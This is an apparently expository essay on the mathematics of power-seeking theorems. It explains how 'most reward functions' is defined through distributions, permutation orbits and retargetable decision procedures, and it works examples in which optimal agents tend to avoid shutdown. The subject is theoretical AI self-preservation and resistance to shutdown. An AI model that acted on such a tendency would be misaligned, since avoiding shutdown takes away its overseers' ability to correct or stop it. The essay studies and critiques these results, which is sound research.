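# What "most reward functions" means in power-seeking theorems

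## What a power-seeking theorem says, and why "most" needs a definition

A power-seeking theorem typically shows that, in an environment with a certain structure, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the results that most later theorems build on. They worked in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A goal there is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the environment. The numbers can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many reward functions, and "most" of an infinite collection has no fixed meaning. Researchers have defined it in several ways, and how strong a conclusion a theorem supports depends on which definition it uses.

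### From "a wide range of goals" to a theorem

The idea is older than the theorems. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show a common set of "basic drives" unless something explicitly counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard wording and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. (A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.) His first example is survival. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it will often have a reason to preserve itself even if it attaches no value to its own existence.

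Examples alone can't settle such a claim, because they exist on both sides. Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a companion to the paper, opens with three goals: making paperclips, turning webcam pixels blue, and making people look happy. An agent with any of these would have reason to resist shutdown, gain computing resources and prevent changes to its goal. But Turner acknowledges in the same post that a sceptic can list counterexamples. For any state of the environment, however unattractive, some reward function gives that state the highest reward, and an agent with that reward function should go there if it cares enough about the long run. The claim therefore has to be about the proportion of reward functions that lead to power-seeking.

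Bostrom's wording doesn't specify a proportion of goals. His thesis refers to "a wide range" of goals, while his lead-in to it refers to "almost any final goal", which is a much stronger claim. Ten thousand assorted goals would ordinarily count as a wide range, but they could be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A theorem needs a way to count or measure goals, and a threshold. The basic power-seeking theorems set the threshold at one half, so a further result about the size of the majority is needed to support "almost any".

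Turner and colleagues also replaced Bostrom's "intelligent agents" with optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that do as well as possible under a given reward function. They replaced his "wide range of situations" with environments that have certain symmetries, and the theorems apply to those environments.

It is less clear how much of Bostrom's conclusion still holds when it is stated as a theorem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates: that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems address part of this objection,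 since a reward function can cover everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. That still leaves the step from most reward functions to most agents, which depends heavily on what "most" means. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), moves from the result that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation to the suggestion that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This goes from a claim about a collection of functions to a claim about the probability of an event, and only some meanings of "most" allow it.

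### States, rewards and the three-outcome example

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finite sets of states and actions. An MDP specifies the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. In the video game Pac-Man, which Turner and colleagues use as an illustration, a state is everything on the screen at one moment and an action is a direction to move in. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state. An MDP normally includes a reward function, such as the score in Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and ask what happens as the reward function varies.

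An agent that collects rewards for ever needs a way to add them up. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1/2, a reward is worth half as much if it is one step away and a quarter as much if it is two steps away. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted sum of expected rewards from there, and an optimal policy has the highest value attainable. As γ approaches 1, rewards along the way matter less and less compared with the long-run average reward per step. A policy that maximises this average is called average-optimal. For example, a traveller following such a policy would accept any journey, however unpleasant, to settle in the best town.

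In a terminal state, every action leads back to the same state, so the agent collects that state's reward forever. The "game over" screen in Pac-Man is a terminal state, and models of this kind often represent shutdown as one too.

In a small example, an agent starts in a state with two actions. One shuts it down, which leads to outcome A. The other keeps it on and takes it to a waiting state W, from which it moves at the next step to either outcome B or outcome C. B could be sorting parcels and C sweeping floors. Once the agent reaches any of the three outcomes, it stays there for ever, so it can choose between B and C only if it doesn't shut down.

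Write R(A), R(B), R(C) and R(W) for the rewards. Shutting down yields R(A) at every step from the next one on. Staying on yields R(W) once and after that the better of R(B) and R(C). If we discount both streams and divide out the factor they share, γ/(1 − γ), staying on is optimal when

(1 − γ) × R(W) + γ × max(R(B), R(C)) ≥ R(A).

Suppose R(A) is 2, R(W) is 0 and the better of R(B) and R(C) is 3. Staying on is then optimal only if γ is at least 2/3, and a less patient agent does better to shut down at once. For an average-optimal agent, R(W) doesn't affect the choice. The agent stays on if the better of R(B) and R(C) is higher than R(A), shuts down if R(A) is higher, and can do either if they are equal.

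### Why an infinite set has no majority of its own

Counting reward functions does not show that most of them favour staying on in this example, even though two of the three outcomes lie on that side. Mathematicians say two infinite sets are the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. Each reward function here can be paired with one that has the same R(B) and R(C) but replaces R(A) with max(R(B), R(C)) + exp(R(A)). The exponential is always positive, so the new function favours shutdown, and every function that favours shutdown comes from exactly one original. In this sense, there are as many reward functions that favour shutdown as there are reward functions in total.

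One way to define "most" is with a measure, which assigns sizes to sets of reward functions, much as area assigns sizes to regions on a map. A probability distribution is a measure with a total of 1, and under it "most" can mean more than half. If the three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, each is equally likely to be the largest, so staying on is optimal with probability 2/3. If R(A) is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, it exceeds 1 half the time and is then always the largest. In the other half, it is the largest one time in three, so shutdown is now optimal with probability 2/3. The environment is the same and both distributions are uniform, but widening the range of R(A) changed which action is optimal for most reward functions.

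Turner and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. If a distribution puts all its weight on a single reward function, any action that is optimal for that function is optimal with probability 1. They observe that what optimal policies tend to do "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs". They still maintain that some actions are optimal for more reward functions than others, and they defend this claim by grouping reward functions.

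To define "most" by grouping, we divide the infinite set of reward functions into finite groups and count how many functions in each group favor each option. We say that most reward functions favor an option only if it wins or ties in every group. Each group is finite, so we can count an ordinary majority within it, and we don't have to decide how much weight each group carries. Turner and colleagues put two reward functions in the same group when they contain the same rewards and differ only in which state gets which reward.

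Counting within groups avoids one arbitrary choice but still depends on another, how to group the functions. Since the two sides of the example are equally numerous, someone could instead sort the same functions into groups of three, each with two that favour shutdown and one that favours staying on, and put ties in separate groups. Shutdown would then have the majority in every group of three. Grouping by swapped rewards is better justified because it treats all states alike, but the infinite set does not require it. Counting also gives every member of a group equal weight, though Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

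Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, addresses the same problem in decision theory, where a utility function assigns numbers to final outcomes. He reads "most final goals" as a claim about an agent with a randomly generated utility function, then asks which probability distributions over utility functions express only ignorance of the agent's goals. He settles on a family of distributions rather than a single one. Its main requirement is that swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged. The lopsided box above fails this requirement because it allows A higher rewards than it allows B or C. Tarsney makes the requirement explicit, though whether ignorance justifies it is a separate question.

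### How often an action is optimal, and how much a state is worth

The theorems apply "most" to two different quantities. One is the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action at a given state and discount rate, when the reward function is drawn from a distribution D. Tied actions all count as optimal, so if every reward function in D gives all states the same reward, every action has an optimality probability of 1. In the three-outcome example, with an average-optimal agent, the optimality probability of shutdown is the probability that R(A) is at least as large as both R(B) and R(C).

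The other quantity belongs to states. On one prominent philosophical view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turn this into a number that they call POWER, in capitals. They start from the optimal value V(s, γ), the value of an optimal policy from state s. For a single reward function R it measures how well the agent can do by that goal from that state. Averaged over D, it measures how well the agent can do across many goals. Two corrections then give the definition:

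POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions from D, and rewards have to stay within some bounds so that the average exists. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control. The factor in front deals with scale. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

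In the example, the POWER of A is the average of R(A), since an agent in A can get no other reward. The POWER of the waiting state is the average of max(R(B), R(C)), since the agent will pick the better of the two. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, these averages are 1/2 and 2/3. An action seeks more POWER than another when it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, so staying on seeks more POWER than shutting down. This ranking also depends on the distribution D. If D always gives A a reward of 1 and every other state 0, shutting down leads to the state with the most POWER.

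The action that seeks more POWER need not be the one that is optimal more often, because optimality probability measures only how often an option is optimal, while POWER also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the reward function assigns 1 to A and 0 to B and C, and that otherwise it assigns 100 to B and 0 to A and C. An average-optimal agent then shuts down nine times in ten, even though the waiting state has a POWER of 10 and A has a POWER of 0.9.

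That distribution is contrived, but Turner and colleagues find the same mismatch with independent, evenly spread rewards. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first action has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, so it is suboptimal for most reward functions. "Most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open" and "keeping options open leads to more POWER" are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own proof.

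"Most" has four main senses in the literature. In the first, every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution (IID, short for "independent and identically distributed"), and "most" refers to the probability that the resulting reward function favours an option. The second involves permuting a function's rewards among the states in every possible way and checking that at least as many of the variants strictly favour one option as strictly favour its rival. The third counts settings of the parameters that steer an agent's choice, rather than reward functions, and no longer requires the agent to act optimally. The fourth and narrowest counts only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and "most" refers to what most of those goals favour in a new situation.

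## Counting over permutations of a reward function

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution over reward functions by grouping each function with its permutations and counting within each group.

### Permutations, orbits and the definition of "most"

A permutation φ relabels the states. Applying it to a reward function R produces a new function, φ·R, which gives state φ(s) the reward that R gave s. If φ swaps only states A and B, then φ·R swaps their rewards. The orbit of R is the set of all functions that permutations can produce from R. If R gives n states n different rewards, its orbit has n! members, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller, and a function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit.

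In the three-outcome example, shutting down leads to A, and staying on lets the agent choose between B and C. Suppose the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes. An average-optimal agent chooses the outcome with the highest reward, so its choice in each case depends only on which outcome gets the 10.

| R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
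| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Four arrangements favour staying on and two favour shutdown. The full orbit also moves rewards into and out of the start state and the waiting state W, so with five different rewards it has 120 members. Whichever two rewards land on the start state and W, there are six ways to arrange the other three over A, B and C, and four of the six favour staying on. The ratio therefore stays the same, with 80 members favouring staying on and 40 favouring shutdown.

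Definition 6.5 of the paper uses this kind of count to define "most". One option does at least as well as another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. The formal version is more general. It applies to probability distributions over reward functions, with permutations rearranging the rewards in the same way, and it can compare any two numbers that depend on the distribution, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions or the POWER of two states. For a single reward function, an action's optimality probability is either 1 or 0, so a member strictly favours staying on when staying on is optimal and shutting down is not.

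Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. A member abstains if both actions are optimal for it. If the agent has more than two actions, a member also abstains when some third action beats both, since both then have an optimality probability of 0. The definition depends only on which side has more votes, no matter how many members abstain.

The inequality has to hold in every orbit, so no weighting of the orbits can reverse the result, as long as members of the same orbit count equally. A single orbit with a majority the other way would refute the claim.

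### Why the smaller set of options cannot win

There are infinitely many orbits, so the proof uses a single swap that works in all of them. In the three-outcome example, shutdown is strictly better when R(A) is higher than both R(B) and R(C). Swapping the rewards of A and B then puts the highest reward at B, which makes staying on strictly better. Swapping again recovers the original function, so two different functions never become the same one. Each function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner in the same orbit that favours staying on, so functions favouring shutdown cannot outnumber those favouring staying on in any orbit.

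In the table, the swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. It exchanges the last two rows, in which C has the highest reward. Those two rows are the extra ones that favour staying on. The argument doesn't work in reverse because they still favour staying on after the swap.

The general proof replaces A with a set of options, and B with a copy of that set inside a larger set. An option is a whole course of behaviour, which Turner and colleagues describe by the expected number of visits it makes to each state, counting a visit t steps ahead as γ^t. The option's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its visit count. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if some permutation of the states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger set. The permutation must also undo itself when applied twice, so it can only swap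 states in pairs or leave them where they are.

Write small(R) for the best value in the smaller set under the reward function R, and large(R) for the best value in the larger set. If we relabel the options and move the rewards in the same way, no value changes. The best value in the smaller set under R is therefore the best value in its copy under φ·R. The copy lies inside the larger set, so small(R) ≤ large(φ·R). The same reasoning applied to φ·R gives small(φ·R) ≤ large(R), because applying φ twice restores R. Now suppose that the smaller set strictly wins under R. Then

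small(φ·R) ≤ large(R) < small(R) ≤ large(φ·R),

and the larger set strictly wins under φ·R. The sizes of the rewards play no part in this. When there are other options besides these two sets, optimality needs a further condition, because an option has to beat everything else the agent could do as well. The swap must not disturb the competition from those other options, and the theorems include conditions to ensure this.

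### Which results hold at every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at one state. Its main condition is that the courses of behaviour open to the agent after a contain a copy of those open after a′. The match has to be exact in timing as well as in layout, since visits count for less the later they come. Two conclusions then hold for most of every orbit, at every discount rate from 0 to 1:

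- Action a leads, on average, to at least as much POWER as a′, provided the agent can't get back to the original state after taking a′.
- Action a has at least as high an optimality probability as a′, provided the only way from the original state to anything that lies beyond a or a′ is to take one of those actions there, or an action with identical effects.

If the agent has some course of behaviour after a that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, then the reverse claims fail at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

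The three-outcome example does not meet the main condition. Shutdown takes the agent to A in one step, while staying on takes it through W to B or C in two, and no relabelling of states turns a one-step route into a two-step route. The count can then favour shutdown. For example, when γ is 1/2, assigning the rewards −10, −1, 0, 0 and 0 to the five states in every possible way produces 20 different reward functions. Shutdown is strictly better for 9 of them, staying on is strictly better for 7, and 4 are ties. This happens because an agent that stays on has to collect the reward at the waiting state W. For any other γ between 0 and 1, the count is still 9 to 7 if we replace −10 with a number below −1/(1 − γ). Shutdown therefore wins the count in at least one orbit for every γ between 0 and 1.

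The condition would hold if shutdown also took an extra step, through a powering-down state P. Swapping P with W and A with B would then turn the route through P to A into the route through W to B. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions would favour staying on as would favour shutdown, however patient the agent was.

Theorem 6.13 applies to many more environments, but only to average-optimal agents. Their choices depend on the share of time they spend in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution. Examples include staying in B for ever and alternating for ever between two states, with half the time in each. The theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviours the agent can reach from the same state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, and neither set may share a state with any behaviour outside both sets that is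 uniquely best for some reward function. For most of every orbit, the larger set is then at least as likely to contain an average-optimal behaviour. The reverse claim fails if the larger set also has a behaviour outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function.

In the three-outcome example, the larger set consists of staying in B and staying in C, and the smaller set consists of staying in A. The detour through W no longer matters for an average-optimal agent, so the orbit that favoured shutdown by 9 to 7 at γ = 1/2 now favours staying on by 8 to 2, with 10 ties.

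Corollary 6.14 gives the result about shutdown. It applies when there are at least two states that the agent can be certain of reaching and can then stay in for ever. For each such state, in most of every orbit, the probability that at least one other long-run behaviour is average-optimal is at least as high as the probability that staying in that state is. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim fails.

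The corollary applies to any state in which an agent could settle, not only to shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay there for ever, though they may well pass through. Shutdown, however, is terminal, so a tendency not to end up there is a tendency not to enter it at all. In their Pac-Man case, moving left kills the player at once, while other directions leave thousands of long-run behaviours available. Most reward functions in every orbit therefore favour not going left, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

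The paper proves less about agents that discount the future only slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimality probability to future work.

### What permutations add to independent rewards

Counting over orbits drops the IID assumption that every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution. In the earlier lopsided case, R(A) ranges evenly from 0 to 2 and the other two rewards from 0 to 1, so shutdown is optimal with probability 2/3. If we permute only the three outcomes, this distribution has an orbit of three members. The other two members give the wider range to B or to C, and under each of them staying on is optimal with probability 5/6. So staying on is more likely to be optimal than shutdown under two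 of the three members. This count does not assume that A's range equals B's, or that rewards are spread evenly at all.

Counting permutations is also useful when the reward function is known. Suppose a designer writes a function that gives A a reward of 10 and the other outcomes less. An average-optimal agent with this function will shut down, which is consistent with the theorems. The theorems imply that at least as many permutations of these rewards would make the agent stay on as would make it shut down. How much this matters depends on whether the designer could have mistakenly written one of the permutations that make the agent stay on.

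The same conclusions for IID rewards follow as a special case, by Lemma B.3. Relabelling the states leaves an IID distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and an inequality that holds for most of every orbit must hold for that member. In the three-outcome example, staying on is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down for an average-optimal agent under any IID distribution. The proofs of the strictness clauses also use the fact that the orbit has one member. For continuous, bounded IID rewards, the inequality in favour of the larger set is strict, so the reverse inequality fails for that orbit.

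A tendency under one IID distribution does not guarantee a majority in every orbit. For example, suppose an agent can either go to A for certain or toss a fair coin that sends it to B or C, where it then stays. An average-optimal agent prefers the coin if the average of R(B) and R(C) is higher than R(A).

| R(A) | R(B) | R(C) | Value of the coin | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Certain outcome |
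| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Coin |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Coin |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Coin |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | −5 | Certain outcome |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 | Certain outcome |

The coin is better for two of the three reward functions in the orbit of (10, 0, 0), but the certain outcome is better for two of the three in the orbit of (0, 0, −10). Neither action wins or ties in every orbit, so no claim about most reward functions holds in either direction. Theorem 6.13 does not apply because the coin produces a single long-run behaviour, half a chance of B and half a chance of C, and no relabelling turns that into the certainty of A. The swap argument depends on the agent being able to choose between B and C, but here the coin flip determines which one occurs.

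### Limits built into the definition

Giving an orbit's members equal weight is a stipulation, and unequal weights need separate treatment. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown would aim for one of the two rows in the first table that favour it, and the count of four to two doesn't estimate how often that designer would miss. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to specify members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. This claim about designers is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it.

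The comparisons hold in pairs but may not hold jointly, according to a footnote in the paper. In the paper's running example, a terminal state has less POWER than a second state for most distributions, and the second state has less POWER than a third state for most distributions. But most distributions may not rank all three in that order, because the members of an orbit that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the other.

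Two comparisons can each hold for most of a reward function's orbit even if both hold together for only a minority of it. Suppose an average-optimal agent faces three doors, leading to one, two and four final outcomes, and the seven outcomes all have different rewards. The best outcome behind the two-outcome door beats the single outcome in 2/3 of all arrangements of the rewards, and the best behind the four-outcome door beats the best behind the two-outcome door in 2/3 as well. But the four-outcome door ranks first, the two-outcome door second and the one-outcome door last in only 8/21 of arrangements, or about 38 per cent.

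Ties are a further weakness. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. One of the 100 outcomes has a reward of −10 and the rest have 0. If we again permute only the outcomes, the orbit has 100 members. An average-optimal agent strictly prefers to stay on when the −10 falls on the shutdown outcome. In the other 99 arrangements it can get 0 either way and is indifferent. Under the definition, staying on wins by 1 to 0. Lemma B.2 of the paper states the weaker conclusion that the favoured option is at least as good as the other for at least half of every orbit, and here that half could consist entirely of indifferent functions. For a constant reward function the count is 0 to 0, which satisfies the definition in both directions. Showing that more than half of an orbit strictly favours an option requires stronger assumptions.

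### Three disputed cases

In 2021 a critic argued with Turner online about which environments the theorems cover, and offered several apparent counterexamples. One is a chain of states. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, but it can never go back, and the last state amounts to shutdown. Staying keeps more options open, but the critic pointed out that in most of these states, most reward functions make it optimal to move on when γ is close to 1.

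The critic is right about the chain. If it has five states with five different rewards, an average-optimal agent that starts in the first state stays there in only 24 of the 120 possible arrangements of the rewards. When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ = 1, the first state has a POWER of 5/6 and the second has 4/5. Staying is therefore the more POWER-seeking action, but it is usually not optimal.

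Turner replied that average-optimal policies still tend to end up somewhere other than the last state. This is also correct and follows from Corollary 6.14, since the agent ends in the last state in only 24 of the 120 arrangements. He explained that we can conclude one action both seeks more POWER and tends to be optimal only if the long-run behaviours available after the two actions don't overlap. In the chain they do overlap, because an agent that stays put can still move on later. Turner and colleagues describe the case that meets the condition as a fork in the road, where each action rules out everything beyond the other. Turner agreed that the condition needed more explanation. The condition also matters for shutdown, because an agent in the fourth state of the chain can end up in only two places, and it moves into shutdown in half of the arrangements.

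The paper suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The critic objected that most reward functions are either indifferent to the vase or favour breaking it. The critic reasoned that swapping intact and broken vases in every state would turn each function that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it, so functions that favour preserving it could not be in the majority. Turner answered that a robot with an intact vase can do everything that a robot with a broken one can do, and can also break the vase later. He said his claim concerned only the immediate choice, and accepted that robots might tend to break the vase eventually.

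A room with four states after the start is enough to check both arguments. The robot moves first to the middle of the room and then to the far end, where it stays. It can break the vase on either move and can't mend it. Swapping intact with broken turns the route with the vase broken from the outset into the route with the vase intact throughout, so the conditions of Proposition 6.9 hold. Now give two of the four states a reward of 1 and the other two 0, with γ = 0.9:

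| States with reward 1 | Better first move |
|---|---|
| Middle intact, end intact | Keep the vase |
| Middle intact, end broken | Keep the vase |
| Middle broken, end intact | Keep the vase |
| Middle broken, end broken | Break the vase |
| Middle intact, middle broken | Tie |
| End intact, end broken | Tie |

Three arrangements favour keeping the vase on the first move, one favours breaking it, and two are ties. The critic's flip does not always turn an arrangement that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it, because it turns the second row into the third and both favour keeping the vase on the first move. The flip does work for an average-optimal robot, for which only the long run matters in this room. There, it pairs each arrangement that favours a broken vase with one that favours an intact vase. The critic was also right that indifferent reward functions exist, though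 the definition does not count them.

Proposition 6.9 would be harder to apply if the robot could return to its starting state. Because both actions begin in that state, the permutation has to leave it in place, so it could no longer swap intact with broken in every state.

The critic's objection about Pac-Man is more damaging to the paper's examples. If a ghost moves at random, the player can't be certain of reaching any particular final state, because the final state records where the ghosts are. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply, because it requires states that the agent can reach with certainty. Theorem 6.13 is hard to apply for the same reason as in the coin choice, since a probability distribution over many final states is not a copy of one final state. These results therefore don't prove that survival is optimal for most of every orbit in such a game, though it might still be, because the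 theorems give sufficient conditions and not necessary ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of behaviours that are only "almost similar" to future work.

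## Counting over the settings of a decision procedure

The permutation results apply to agents that follow an optimal policy, and few real systems do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) keeps the counting over orbits but drops the assumption of optimality. "Most" now ranges over the settings of a parameter that a decision procedure takes as input. If the parameter is a reward function and the procedure finds an optimal policy for it, we get the earlier theorems. But the procedure can also be a planner that stops at a good-enough plan, a random choice, or a training run that takes in a reward function and produces a trained agent.

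### What the count compares

The procedure has a parameter θ, and f(X | θ) is the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X at a given setting of θ. The theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes, S, with a larger one, L. In the three-outcome example, S contains only A, the outcome if the agent shuts down, and L contains B and C. A setting of θ favours L if f(L | θ) > f(S | θ), and favours S if f(L | θ) < f(S | θ).

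L has an n-fold majority if, in every orbit,

number of settings that favour L ≥ n × number of settings that favour S.

When n is 1 and θ is a probability distribution over reward functions, this is the definition Turner and colleagues used. As before, we leave out ties. Of the remaining settings, at least n/(n + 1) favour L, which is a half when n is 1, two thirds when n is 2 and 99 per cent when n is 99. If we include the ties, it follows only that at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit either favours L or is indifferent.

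The count does not measure how strongly a setting favours one side. A setting that makes the procedure stay on with probability 0.51 and shut down with probability 0.49 adds one to the count for staying on, and so does a setting that makes it certain to stay on.

### Retargetability and the counting proof

Definition 3.3 of the paper generalises the swap of rewards between A and B. A procedure is simply retargetable from S to L if a single permutation φ turns every setting that favours S into one that favours L. In symbols, for every θ,

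if f(S | θ) > f(L | θ), then f(S | φ·θ) < f(L | φ·θ).

This is enough for a majority with n = 1, because φ never turns two different settings into the same one.

A bigger majority takes several permutations. Under Definition 3.5, a procedure is n-fold retargetable from S to L if we can choose permutations φ₁ to φₙ for each orbit that meet three conditions. They must hold for every setting θ in the orbit that favours S:

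1. Every permutation changes the choice, so that f(S | φᵢ·θ) < f(L | φᵢ·θ) for each i.
2. Every permuted setting φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ, the set of settings under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never arrive at the same setting, even from different starting points. That is, φᵢ·θ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i and j differ and θ′ also favours S.

By Theorem 3.6, an n-fold retargetable procedure gives L an n-fold majority. The proof applies to any orbit. If m of its members favour S, the first permutation turns them into m allowed settings that favour L, all different because undoing the permutation recovers the originals. The second permutation produces another m settings that favour L, and by the third condition none of them is among the first m. After n permutations there are n × m different settings that favour L.

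For an average-optimal agent in the three-outcome example, two swaps do the work. The rewards below are in the order A, B, C.

| Setting that favours shutdown | After swapping A and B | After swapping A and C |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0) | (0, 5, 10) |
| (10, 0, 5) | (0, 10, 5) | (5, 0, 10) |

The four permuted settings are all different and all favour staying on, so the maximiser is 2-fold retargetable. In every orbit, therefore, at least two thirds of the settings that aren't ties favour staying on.

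The result fails without the third condition. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and a procedure shuts down when the rewards for A, B and C are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1) and stays on otherwise. Swapping A and B turns each of these three settings into one where the procedure stays on, and so does swapping A and C. But both swaps lead to the same three settings, so the procedure stays on in three settings, not six, and shuts down in three.

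### Counting copies

Turner and Tadepalli use a theorem to avoid checking the three conditions separately for every procedure. It covers any procedure whose chance of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Here θ assigns a utility to each outcome. An option is a set of probabilities over outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If L contains n copies of S, L has an n-fold majority. For each copy, there must be a permutation that swaps it with S, undoes itself when applied twice, and leaves the other copies and the full list of options unchanged.

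The proof follows the earlier one for optimal policies, but compares the chances of choosing from each set instead of the best values in them. Exchanging S with one of its copies in L turns any setting that favours S into one that favours L, because a procedure can't be more likely to choose from part of L than from the whole. In the new setting, the procedure is also more likely to choose from that copy than from any other copy. Two different permutations therefore can't produce the same setting, which is the third condition.

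L can have more options than S and still be chosen under fewer arrangements of the utilities if it does not contain copies of S. Suppose S offers only A, with certainty, and L contains two gambles, one giving B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, and the other the reverse. Two of the outcomes have a utility of 10 and the third has 0. If A has the 0, a maximiser gambles. If B or C has it, a maximiser chooses A, which has a utility of 10, while the better gamble has an expected utility of 7. S is therefore chosen in two of the three arrangements, although L has twice as many options. L contains no copy of S because relabelling the outcomes cannot turn a certainty into a gamble.

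The theorem also rounds down the number of copies of S in L. If S has two outcomes and L has three, L contains only one whole copy of S, so the guaranteed share is one half. For a maximiser with five different utilities, the true share is three fifths. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a version with fractional n but do not prove it.

Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that more options would mean a bigger majority, so that an action leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. The later paper proves this in terms of copies. Its Corollary D.12 strengthens the earlier result about shutdown for average-optimal agents. If there are n states, apart from a given state, that the agent can be certain of reaching and can then stay in for ever, avoiding the given state has an n-fold majority. In the toy environment of the 2021 paper, the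 agent can settle in a terminal state by going up, or in any of three other states by going left or right. The earlier theorem showed that avoiding the terminal state is average-optimal for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit, and the corollary raises this to three quarters.

Justifying Bostrom's phrase "almost any final goal" would take a result of this kind. If the agent has 999 other places to settle, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least 99.9 per cent of the reward functions in every orbit, counting those that are indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they offer that figure as an illustration and do not calculate it. Ghosts that move at random would cause the same problem here as they did for the earlier theorems.

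### Procedures that pass and procedures that fail

The table below applies several decision procedures to the six arrangements of the rewards 10, 5 and 0 over A, B and C. A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is a "temperature". Its choices become more random as T rises. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose reward reaches some threshold.

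| Procedure | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, T = 100 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice of outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 6 | 0 |

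Every procedure except the last satisfies the definition with n = 2. Shutdown is not favoured in more arrangements than survival at any satisficing threshold, so the count gives no reason to expect an agent that accepts a good-enough result to be less inclined than a maximiser to keep its options open. In a table caption, Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under a maximiser, a minimiser, a Boltzmann-rational agent and a satisficer alike. That is correct for the first three, but for the satisficer, with their threshold of 3, their own entries show a strict preference in only two of the six arrangements and ties in the other four. The theorem still holds, because none of the six favours shutdown.

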